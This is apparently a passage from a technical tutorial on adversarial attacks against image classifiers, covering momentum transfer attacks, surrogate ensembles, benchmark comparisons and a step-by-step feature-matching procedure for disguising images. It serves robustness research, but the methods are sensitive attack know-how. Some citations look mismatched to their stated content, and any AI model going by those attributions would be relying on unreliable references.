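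Automatic detection of gradient masking is still at an early stage. *Auto-ART* measures how far an attack is from converging, and this measure flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and evidence that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack automates much of the last two, but the tester still has to design the adaptive attack by hand.

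## Attacking a model through a surrogate

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can run the whole attack on a surrogate and submit only the finished image. This works because networks trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, so their gradients partly agree. The linear approximation behind FGSM shows how little agreement an attack needs. Write gˢ for the surrogate's gradient and gᵗ for the target's. An FGSM step computed on the surrogate changes the target's loss by about

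$$J_t(x+\delta) - J_t(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g^t_i \,\mathrm{sign}(g^s_i)$$

Suppose all n entries of the target's gradient have the same size m, and a fraction q of them have the same sign as the surrogate's. The sum is then εmn(2q − 1). With q = 0.55, the target's loss rises a tenth as much as it would in a white-box attack, so a budget of 16 has the predicted effect of a white-box budget of 1.6. That can be enough to fool an undefended network.

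The later steps of an iterative attack may help less than the first to fool the target model. They follow the surrogate's gradient at images the attack has already altered, where the gradient may reflect details of the surrogate's decision boundary that no other network shares. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as generalisation. By this analogy, FGSM underfits, because its single linear step often fails to fool even the surrogate, and I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate.

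### Momentum against other networks

Dong and colleagues tested this on seven ImageNet networks. Four had ordinary training, and three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, some made on other networks. They attacked 1,000 validation images that the networks had classified correctly, using ten steps, μ = 1 and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives success rates in per cent for altered images made on Inception v3.

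| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate against the three ordinary targets without lowering it on the surrogate. Wang, Lin and colleagues found a similar gain when they repeated the test with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target: I-FGSM succeeded 20.3% of the time and MI-FGSM 44.5%.

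Success rates depend heavily on the pair of networks and on which one is the surrogate. MI-FGSM images made on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% when the networks swapped roles. Success rates also depend on the task. In experiments by Tao, Long and colleagues with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 47.2% of ImageNet photographs but 23.9% of Chinese traffic signs.

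### Fusing several surrogates

If a surrogate is like a training example, using several should reduce overfitting. Dong and colleagues combine K networks by averaging their logits,

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

and then run MI-FGSM on the cross-entropy loss of the fused logits. Each step has to run backpropagation through every network. They compared this with averaging the networks' probabilities and averaging their losses, each time attacking three networks and testing the images on a fourth. The table gives success rates on the fourth network. In the last column, the attack uses fused logits but no momentum.

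| Held-out target | Logits | Probabilities | Losses | Logits, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 43.5 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of logits to the finer detail they carry about each network's output. The two-class gradient suggests a more specific reason. All three methods sum the same vectors, ∇z_other − ∇z_y for each network, but weight them differently. Averaging the losses weights network k's vector by 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is its probability for the true class. Averaging the probabilities weights it by pₖ(1 − pₖ), apart from a factor common to all the networks. Averaging the logits weights all the networks equally.

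Suppose one network still gives the true class a probability of 0.999 and another has already dropped to 0.1. Loss averaging gives the second network 900 times the weight of the first, and probability averaging gives it about 90 times. Both methods therefore direct most of the attack's effort at a network it has already fooled. With logit averaging, the attack keeps working on both networks. The ranking in the table matches this argument, although a network with large logits can still dominate a fused attack.

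Ensembles also had some success against the adversarially trained networks. With six surrogates and 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the held-out network 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, about twice as often as I-FGSM. However, two of the six surrogates had the same kind of adversarial training as the target, so the attacker had a good idea of the defence. Targeted attacks remained weak even with six surrogates and a budget of 48, succeeding 11.4% to 17.6% of the time on ordinary networks and less than 1% of the time on adversarially trained ones.

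The method won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16, and ran every attack against every submitted defence. The winning untargeted entry fused the logits of eight networks, four of which had some form of adversarial training, so the wins show the combined strength of momentum and a well-chosen ensemble.

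### Why momentum might help

Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and found that momentum increases it. Much of this increase follows from the formula. With μ = 1, the accumulators after nine and ten steps share nine gradients, so their similarity would be √0.9, or about 0.95, even if all ten gradients had the same length and were at right angles to one another. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it doesn't show whether this steadiness makes the images transfer. The sweep over μ suggests that steadiness is at most part of the reason, since μ = 2 makes the steps steadier still but transfer worse.

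Dong and colleagues interpret the steadier path as an escape from poor local maxima, but they did not test this. If "poor" means that the surrogate's loss is low, later evidence counts against their interpretation. AdaMI, the adaptive attack by Tao, Long and colleagues, increases the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM does, yet its success on Inception v3 is only 1.6 points higher. The interpretation only restates the finding if "poor" means that other networks do not share the maximum.

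They also suggest that momentum may help by making the perturbation longer in the L2 norm, but length alone is not enough. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, so no other attack under the same L∞ limit can make a longer perturbation, yet it transfers less well than MI-FGSM. The same is true under an L2 limit. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, a single step that used the whole budget succeeded 41.0% of the time, ten steps without momentum 39.9%, and ten steps with momentum 67.6%. Length may still contribute to the gap between the two iterative attacks, because both divide the L2 budget into ten equal steps, and the one that changes direction more ends further short of the limit.

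Another idea is that transferable images lie at flat maxima of the surrogate's loss. Suppose this loss has a sharp peak, where it is 10 and falls by 5 for each unit of distance, and a broad peak, where it is 8 and falls by 1. If the target's loss has the same peaks shifted by one unit, it is 5 at the sharp peak's old position and 7 at the broad peak's, so the lower peak transfers better. Wang and colleagues list flat maxima among the lessons of their 2026 benchmark, and attacks that search for them score well on it. But those attacks also average gradients from many points, so their scores don't isolate the effect of flatness. The scores also don't show whether ordinary momentum finds flatter maxima than I-FGSM.

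### Interactions between pixels

The most developed explanation concerns how much the pixels of a perturbation depend on one another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) measure an attack's strength as the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. They write v(S) for this margin when only the pixels in a set S are perturbed. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each pixel a share of the total effect by averaging what perturbing it adds over every order in which the pixels could be perturbed. The interaction between two pixels is their joint share when they are always perturbed together, minus the shares each would get if the other were never perturbed.

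In an image of two pixels, suppose that altering either one alone raises the margin by 1 and altering both raises it by 5. Their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. Computing this for every pair in a real image would be hopeless, but Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that the average over all pairs has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

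Here Ω is the set of all n pixels. The bracketed term is what pixel i adds when it changes last, minus what it adds when it changes first. They hypothesize that a perturbation with strong interactions depends on a delicate pattern fitted to the surrogate, and that another network may not respond to this pattern.

This idea is close to the one about flatness. If the margin is a quadratic function of the pixels with second derivatives Hᵢⱼ, the bracket works out to

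$$\sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

so the average interaction measures a kind of curvature along the perturbation. The formula also shows why comparisons have to match the size of the perturbations, because doubling δ quadruples the interaction.

Wang, Ren and colleagues did match the size of the change. They made images on two ResNets and two DenseNets, varied the attack's penalty on that size, and stopped every run at the same L2 length. They then tested images from each ResNet on the DenseNets and images from each DenseNet on the ResNets. Settings that produced weaker interactions on the surrogate had a larger effect on the target. The interaction explanation is the only one above supported by a size-matched experiment, but that experiment did not vary the momentum.

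The proof linking momentum to interactions concerns a modified attack, which has no sign function or normalisation and uses the plain average of all gradients so far as its accumulator. Over ten steps, the first gradient contributes to all ten averages and has a total weight of 2.93, while the last has a weight of 0.1. Without momentum, each gradient has a weight of 1. Momentum therefore brings the modified attack closer to a single step along the first gradient, and Wang, Ren and colleagues prove separately that single-step perturbations have weaker interactions on average than multi-step ones. This is consistent with MI-FGSM, which moves from I-FGSM towards FGSM as μ grows, but the proof does not cover MI-FGSM as published.

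A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), derives the connection between interactions and transfer from two assumptions. In its argument, weak interactions usually mean that the network spreads its attention fairly evenly among the incorrect classes. A perturbation that relies on a single incorrect class, such as "dog", loses much of its effect on a target model for which "dog" is not the main rival to the correct class.

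The most direct test is to penalise interactions during the attack and see whether transfer improves. Wang, Ren and colleagues report a significant improvement. In the 2026 benchmark, which by default builds attacks of this type on MI-FGSM, the penalty made almost no difference. Success on VGG-16 was 59.4% with the penalty and 57.9% with MI-FGSM alone, and on Inception v3 it was 36.2% and 37.4%. Interactions may therefore be a good indicator of which images transfer even though penalising them adds little, at least when the attack already has momentum.

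### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Each attack described below uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and takes ten steps on each of 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255. The targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences include an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the perturbation before classification.

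The published averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The table's second column leaves it out and averages only over models the attacker did not use.

| Attack | Published average | Without ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
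| AdaMSI-FGM | 39.9 | 34.9 | 64.6 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7 | 50.9 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 44.5 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 88.9 |

Momentum still clearly improves on I-FGSM, but it now provides only a small part of the gain possible with a single surrogate. On unseen targets, MI-FGSM gains about 11 points over I-FGSM, and OPS gains another 57.

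The measured success rates probably include some errors that the attacks did not cause, because the benchmark counts every misclassified image and a defended network also misclassifies some unaltered images. Against the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, MI-FGSM 40.6% and MEF 47.6%. This narrow range suggests that most of those errors would have occurred without any attack.

Extra surrogates also help against these newer targets. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together, the basic ensemble attack fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. MEF using only ResNet-50 does better than that ensemble on all four transformers, but it computes many more gradients per step.

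### Averaging over nearby images

VMI-FGSM corrects the gradient at the current image by looking at its surroundings. It samples points x′ around the image and computes

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_x J(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The attack then adds V to the current gradient before normalising and accumulating it as in MI-FGSM. For example, if a pixel's gradient is 0.3 at the current image but averages −0.1 nearby, V is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4. The corrected gradient is −0.1, so its contribution now pushes the pixel darker. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues computes V at the current image, so the current gradient cancels out and only the neighbourhood average remains. If an implementation reuses V from the previous step, the current gradient still has some influence.

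EMI-FGSM, described earlier, averages over points along a line. In experiments by Wang, Lin and colleagues, the spacing of these points made little difference. The success rate on Inception v4 was 74.4% with evenly spaced points, 74.7% with points drawn uniformly and 73.0% with points drawn from a Gaussian. Drawing points at random from a small box around the image instead gave clearly worse transfer to ordinary networks, though slightly better transfer to adversarially trained ones. Success rose quickly with the number of points up to 11 and slowly after that.

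### Searching for flat maxima

PGN looks for points where the loss is high and its gradient is small. One way to write this is to maximise J − λ‖∇J‖₂, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which has n² entries and is far too large to compute for an image. But the attack only needs the product of H with one direction, u = ∇J/‖∇J‖₂, and the difference between two ordinary gradients approximates that:

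$$H u \approx \frac{\nabla J(x) - \nabla J(x - hu)}{h}$$

Substituting this gives an update direction of

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\Big)\nabla J(x) + \frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla J(x - hu)$$

When λ is below h, this is a weighted average of the gradient at the current image and the gradient a short step away, against the gradient direction. PGN appears to require second derivatives, but it reduces to averaging the gradients at these two points. This is another reason to be careful about attributing PGN's results to flatness.

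MEF approaches flatness through the worst case. An earlier attack of this kind, RAP, solves

$$\max_{x'} \;\min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x' + n,\, y)$$

The inner problem finds the small extra change n that lowers the loss most, and the outer problem raises the loss at that point. In the example with two peaks, the lowest loss within one unit is 5 around the sharp peak and 7 around the broad one, so the broad peak is the better solution. MEF replaces the single worst point with whole neighbourhoods, which it estimates by sampling, and saves computation by reusing gradients from the outer problem in the inner one. It averages 77.5% in the benchmark, compared with 53.6% for RAP.

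### Transforming the input

Resizing an image before classification turns one network into a slightly different one, with the same weights but a new first stage. An attack that applies a random transformation at each step therefore gets something like an ensemble from a single surrogate. The simplest version, DIM, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. It raises MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 49.6%.

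OPS takes this furthest. It combines transformations of the surrogate's input with random perturbations of the image, and in outline its gradient is

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(o_i(x_t + \xi_i),\, y\big)$$

where oᵢ is a randomly chosen transformation and ξᵢ is random noise. The perturbation has to work across all these variants, which leaves less room for patterns that suit only the original network. The next-best transformation attack, L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, averages 76.4%. The lead does not carry over to targeted attacks, where OPS averages 37.7% and L2T 56.6%, although OPS remains far stronger against most of the defences.

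An attack that works well on undefended networks may not work well on defended ones, and vice versa. TIM, which smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, has nearly the same average success rate as MI-FGSM, but it succeeds more often against DiffPure (32.3% versus 13.3%) and less often against the transformer Swin (19.0% versus 28.1%). Testing only one kind of target could therefore make TIM look much better than MI-FGSM, or worse.

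### Convergence and unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues' own results give little support to their conclusion, drawn from the literature, that an optimiser's speed of convergence correlates with transfer. AdaMSI-FGM replaces the sign function with adaptive step sizes to fix MI-FGSM's failure to converge, but it averages 39.9%, only 1.6 points above MI-FGSM and well below VMI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, one of the three attacks they cite as evidence, averages 36.3%, which is lower than MI-FGSM. EMI-FGSM, another of the three, does much better, but it also uses the mean of 11 gradients at each step. I-FGSM already fools the surrogate on 99.6% of the images, so the difficulty is finding a perturbation that also fools other networks, and increasing the surrogate's loss faster does not address that.

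AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM also illustrate a problem with how researchers choose baselines. Wang and colleagues observe that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it. They also found that several input transformation methods that use multiple transformed images do no better than DEM, an early extension of DIM. Some papers compare a new transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which makes it look better than it is, because transformations as a group often outperform those attacks.

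The choice of model weights and the way altered images are stored can also change the results. Wang and colleagues recommend using the current weights of the ResNet models in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, because newer training has made them more robust than the old ones. They also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing them. An attack can change a pixel by 9.6 grey levels, but a PNG file with 8 bits per channel stores only whole levels, so the change becomes 9 or 10.

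Attacks in a comparison may have different budgets. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters an image's compressed code in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and decodes the result. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate across nine networks is 89.9%, higher than every baseline in the paper. But it penalises changes above 16/255 instead of clipping them. Any image within that budget has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 24.05 decibels relative to the original, and the attack's images average 22.26, so at least some exceed the budget. Setting the nominal budget anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255 barely changed the success rate, which also suggests that the penalty did little to limit the attack. The results are therefore not comparable with those of attacks that clip to 16/255.

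### Image quality and running time

Attacks that transfer better usually distort images more, even at the same ε. Tao, Long and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the altered images are more like the originals. The table gives their results with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ε = 8/255 and ten steps. NCS is an attack based on the same neighbourhood sampling as MEF. The times are for batches of 50 images on one A30 GPU.

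| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (%) | FID | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 30.3 | 20.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.4 | 40.5 | – |
| PGN | 59.5 | 56.4 | – |
| NCS | 62.8 | 60.7 | 288.4 |

Momentum almost triples the FID, partly because fewer pixels return towards their original values, which makes the perturbation longer. FID is also computed from the features of an Inception network, so an attack that misleads such networks well tends to raise it even if the change is no more visible. In this table, FID and success on Inception v3 rise together.

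In a user study by Shaar and colleagues, eight participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched images original, but only 19.2% of those altered by GI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that takes some large preliminary steps to initialise the accumulator. The budget was 16/255, the usual one in transfer experiments. These participants could usually see changes that papers often describe as imperceptible.

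Momentum adds almost no computing time, only 0.2 seconds to a run of 20.7 seconds. NCS takes almost 14 times as long as MI-FGSM and uses about 70% more GPU memory. Comparing attacks at equal numbers of steps hides these differences, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report them. Attacks that use generative models can be slower still. On a V100 GPU, Shaar and colleagues measured 0.53 seconds per image for GI-FGSM, 38 for their own attack and 68 for DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model.

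Random resizing and padding improves MI-FGSM without extra gradient computations, because it only changes the input to each one. In experiments by Tao, Long and colleagues, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 54.9%, about 70% of the gain from NCS. On the transformer Swin, it raised the success rate from 25.9% to 35.9%, compared with 49.5% for NCS. A new attack that computes many gradients per step should at least beat MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding.

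## Changing an input until its internal features match a target

White-box and transfer attacks both work on a network's output. Feature matching, which the first section introduced, works on the activations at a chosen layer instead. Write x for the target image, which supplies the features, x_s for the source image, z for its altered version, and f_l for the activations at layer l. The problem, as Yang and colleagues state it, is

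$$\min_{z} \; \|f_l(z) - f_l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The method has several names. Sabour and colleagues call the resulting images "feature adversaries", *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the method a "deep features attack", and Yang and colleagues use the term "feature distillation".

### The procedure

1. Choose a source image, a target image and a layer.
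2. Run the target through the network once and store its activations at layer l. These numbers stay fixed for the whole run.
3. Set z₀ = x_s and the accumulator g₀ = 0.
4. Run the current image up to layer l, compute its distance from the stored activations, and backpropagate from layer l to the pixels.
5. Add the normalised gradient to the accumulator, and move each pixel by α against the accumulator's sign.
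6. Clip each pixel to the budget around the source and to the valid range of pixel values.
7. Measure the remaining feature distance, then stop or return to step 4.

Steps 5 and 6 are the targeted version of MI-FGSM with the feature distance as the loss. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) uses this update with μ = 1 and ten steps of ε/10. It minimises the distance, whereas Yang and colleagues minimise its square. Let r be the difference f_l(z) − f_l(x) and A the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the squared distance is 2Aᵀr, and the gradient of the distance is Aᵀr/‖r‖. These point the same way and the normalisation removes the difference in length, so both losses give the same update. If the features match exactly, r is zero and the normalisation divides zero by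 zero, so the code needs to handle that case.

The remaining distance is easiest to read as a fraction of the starting distance:

$$\rho = \frac{\|f_l(z) - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x_s) - f_l(x)\|_2}$$

ρ starts at 1 and is 0 at an exact match. When ρ is below 0.5, the altered image's features must be closer to the target's than to the source's. They are less than half the original distance from the target's features, so by the triangle inequality they are more than half that distance from the source's.

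### How it differs from a targeted label attack

A targeted label attack starts its backward pass at the logits. With cross-entropy, the gradient there is p − e, where p holds the class probabilities and e has a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other. This gradient has one entry per class and never quite reaches zero, so the attack can always lower its loss a little by raising the chosen class's score relative to the others. Feature matching starts its backward pass from the feature residual r, which has one entry per activation, often thousands. It should stop when the features match, because r is then zero.

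The two also need different things from the user. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, feature matching requires a target image and a layer but no target label. The label usually follows anyway, and for the last layer before the logits it is easy to see why. Suppose class k has the score w_k · f + b_k, where f is the feature vector, and the network assigns the target image to class a. If a leads class k by a margin m_k, the altered image keeps a ahead of k whenever

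$$\|r\|_2 \,\|w_a - w_k\|_2 < m_k$$

With a margin of 6 and a weight difference of length 2, any remaining distance below 3 is close enough. A distance of 3 or more can also be close enough, but this is not guaranteed.

Sabour and colleagues measured how much the units activated by an altered image overlap with those activated by its source. In FC7, a late fully connected layer, 12% of the units active for either image were active for both after feature matching, compared with 39% after a label attack. In the first convolutional layer, the overlap was 78% after feature matching and 94% after a label attack. Feature matching evidently changes more of the network's activity, but some of the gap may come from the size of the perturbations. Their label attack is designed to find the smallest change that produces the chosen label, while feature matching can use any change up to the allowed limit.

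In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) used both objectives to alter photographs of 12 people so that a face-recognition classifier would mistake each person for each of more than 2,600 others. Matching the target person's average features succeeded about 98.3% of the time, and aiming at the corresponding softmax output about 98.4%. Feature matching produced changes that were less visible on average for 11 of the 12 faces. However, the softmax attack minimised a Euclidean distance, and ordinary cross-entropy might have done better.

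### From inverting features to disguising images

Matching features by gradient descent began as a way to look inside networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of an image one can reconstruct from its activations alone. Apart from a constant that rescales the image, they minimised

$$\frac{\|f_l(z) - f_l(x)\|_2^2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_i |z_i|^6 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \left[(z_{i,j+1} - z_{i,j})^2 + (z_{i+1,j} - z_{i,j})^2\right]$$

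The middle term keeps pixel values in a natural range, and the last one penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Together they are a crude prior, a preference for images that look like photographs. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) notes that earlier inversion methods typically needed such a prior or a second network trained to invert the features. The search has no small budget and starts from random noise rather than a source image, so everything specific to x in the result must have come from x's activations.

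The optimiser was gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, three years before Dong and colleagues added momentum to adversarial attacks. An extended version of the work, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), also scaled each pixel's step by its recent gradients and projected the image back into a permitted range of intensities after every step. This is projected gradient descent with momentum, but with a far larger permitted region than an attack would use.

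"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" reconstructed 100 ImageNet pictures from their features at every layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average remaining error was between 8.5% and 25.7% of the typical distance between two images' features. Reconstructions from the early layers were nearly identical to the original pictures. Those from all the convolutional layers were recognisable, but they became fuzzier in the later layers. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained the right parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

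Of their side results, the most important for later work is that when they weakened the prior, the features still matched very accurately but the images barely resembled anything natural. The activations alone therefore do not determine the image. FC7 has 4,096 activations and the input has 154,587 pixel values, so if the layer were linear, the image could change in at least 150,491 independent directions without altering its features. The prior selects one of the many matching images, and a budget around a source image selects a different one.

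Sabour and colleagues made that change, replacing the prior with their budget of 10 grey levels. On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, they matched 100 random pairs at FC7. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the target's. On five other networks, 97% to 100% of altered images got the target's label. The features were also close by a stricter standard. For 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and its target had the same three nearest neighbours among training images of the predicted class.

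They then applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion to the altered images. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, and those from the higher layers looked like the target, although the altered images showed no visible trace of the target. The effect was largely specific to the network used to make the images. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images but usually didn't give them the target's label.

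The table shows the average ρ they reached, with the budget in grey levels. In the untrained versions, each layer has random orthogonal weights.

| Layer and network | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Conv2, untrained | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7, untrained | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

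At FC7, matching works as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon may be a property of the architecture. A close match on its own is therefore poor evidence about what a network has learned. The number of activations doesn't explain the results in any simple way either, since the matches were closer at the third convolutional layer than at a normalisation layer with a third fewer activations.

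They also tested whether the linear approximation behind FGSM could account for their images. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, solved the matching problem for that approximation, and ran the resulting image through the real network. At FC7, the image's features never came closer to the target than about 80% of the original distance, so the gradient at the source is a poor guide to all the changes needed to reach the target.

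### An example in which momentum overshoots

Feature matching has a specific target, so an optimiser can overshoot it. Suppose an image has two pixels and a network has one feature, f(z) = 2z₁ − z₂. The target's feature is 10, and the source image is (0, 0), so its feature is 0. Two methods each take ten sign steps of ε/10, one without momentum and the other with momentum μ = 1.

While the feature is below 10, every step raises z₁ and lowers z₂ by the same amount, so the feature rises by three times the step size. The feature can reach at most 3ε within the budget.

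| ε | Largest value within the budget | Final value, plain steps | Final value, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.6 | 12 |

With ε = 2 or 3, no allowed image reaches the target. The best one is at a corner of the allowed region, and all ten gradients point towards that corner, so momentum makes no difference.

With ε = 4, the goal lies inside the budget. Each step now raises the feature by 1.2, so both methods reach 9.6 after eight steps and 10.8 after nine. The gradient then reverses. The tenth plain step returns the feature to 9.6, but the tenth momentum step raises it to 12, because the one reversed gradient doesn't outweigh the nine upward gradients already in the accumulator. Plain steps therefore end with ρ at 0.04, and momentum ends with ρ at 0.2. More momentum steps would not help much. With clipping and exact arithmetic, the feature would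 stay at 12 until the nineteenth step and then oscillate between 8.4 and 12 indefinitely.

One simple remedy is to return the best image of the run, as Auto-PGD does. Both methods pass through 9.6 at the eighth step, so this gives the same result for both. Lowering μ to 0.5 also works in this case, because the newest gradient then just outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Shortening the steps towards the end would bring either method closer to 10.

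This example is only an illustration, because a real layer has thousands of features that pull each pixel in different directions, and an exact match may not exist within the budget. It does suggest looking for overshooting at deep layers and with large budgets. In the results of Sabour and colleagues, ρ at FC7 hardly falls once the budget exceeds 15, as expected if the best match no longer needed the whole budget. At Conv2, ρ is still falling at a budget of 25.

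Whether momentum helps or hurts feature matching is an open question. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Inkawhich and colleagues report a run of the same matching problem without momentum. The baselines that Inkawhich and colleagues ran without it all use a label loss, so they cannot isolate its effect. Rozsa and colleagues use no momentum. Mahendran and Vedaldi come closest to comparing optimisers. In preliminary inversion experiments, they saw no significant benefit from L-BFGS-B, the optimiser that Sabour and colleagues used, over their gradient method, although L-BFGS-B worked better for generating textures. Their problem had no small budget, so their result is little evidence about steps that repeatedly reach a budget's limit. Anyone who uses the procedure can test the effect of momentum on their own network by running it with μ = 0 and μ = 1, everything else equal, and comparing ρ.

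### Choosing the layer and the form of its activations

The inversion results help explain why shallow layers are hard to match. A unit in AlexNet's first layer depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, and the early layers keep almost all the information in the picture. If only images close to the target produce the target's activations, no image close to the source can match them. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer depends on a patch 163 pixels wide, and the fully connected layers discard much of the picture's exact arrangement, so more images match. If ρ stays high, perhaps above 0.6, however many steps the attack takes, that is a sign that the layer is too shallow. Sabour and colleagues raised the budget for such layers.

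Matching features at a deep layer can still fail. After Sabour and colleagues fine-tuned CaffeNet on a dataset of photographic styles, matching at FC7 often ended far from the target, while matching at the logits still worked. They suspect that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so much that Euclidean distance there was no longer useful. When one layer fails in this way, neighbouring layers are worth trying before changing the optimiser.

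For images meant to fool other networks, the best layer to match depends on the network and its training data. Inkawhich and colleagues found it deep in DenseNet-121 and midway through VGG-19 when both were trained on CIFAR-10, but nearer the input in a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the good layers tended to separate the classes well, but the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best. Testing a range of layers is therefore safer than choosing one by a fixed rule.

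Most of these networks follow each layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and matching features after the ReLU can leave some units without a gradient. Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU is −2 for the current image and 3 for the target. Matching the values before the ReLU gives a difference of −5, and the gradient step raises the unit's value. After the ReLU, the values are 0 and 3, but the ReLU has zero slope at −2, so no gradient passes back through the unit, and it changes only as a side effect of matching other units. When a run fails for this reason, the loss levels off early, and many units that are active for the target are still at zero.

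Matching before the ReLU uses part of the budget to reduce differences that the ReLU would remove anyway. Values of −0.5 and −2 both become zero, so the next layer receives the same input from each, but the loss still includes their difference of 1.5. When this happens, the distance looks poor before the ReLU and much better after it, so it makes sense to record both. Yang and colleagues and Rozsa and colleagues match before the ReLU, which is the safer default for a gradient method. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted both forms and found that neither was consistently better. In the third convolutional layer, the error was 14.4% before the ReLU and 15.1% after, and in the fifth it was 25.7% before and 20.1% after.

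### Choosing the distance, target, budget and stopping rule

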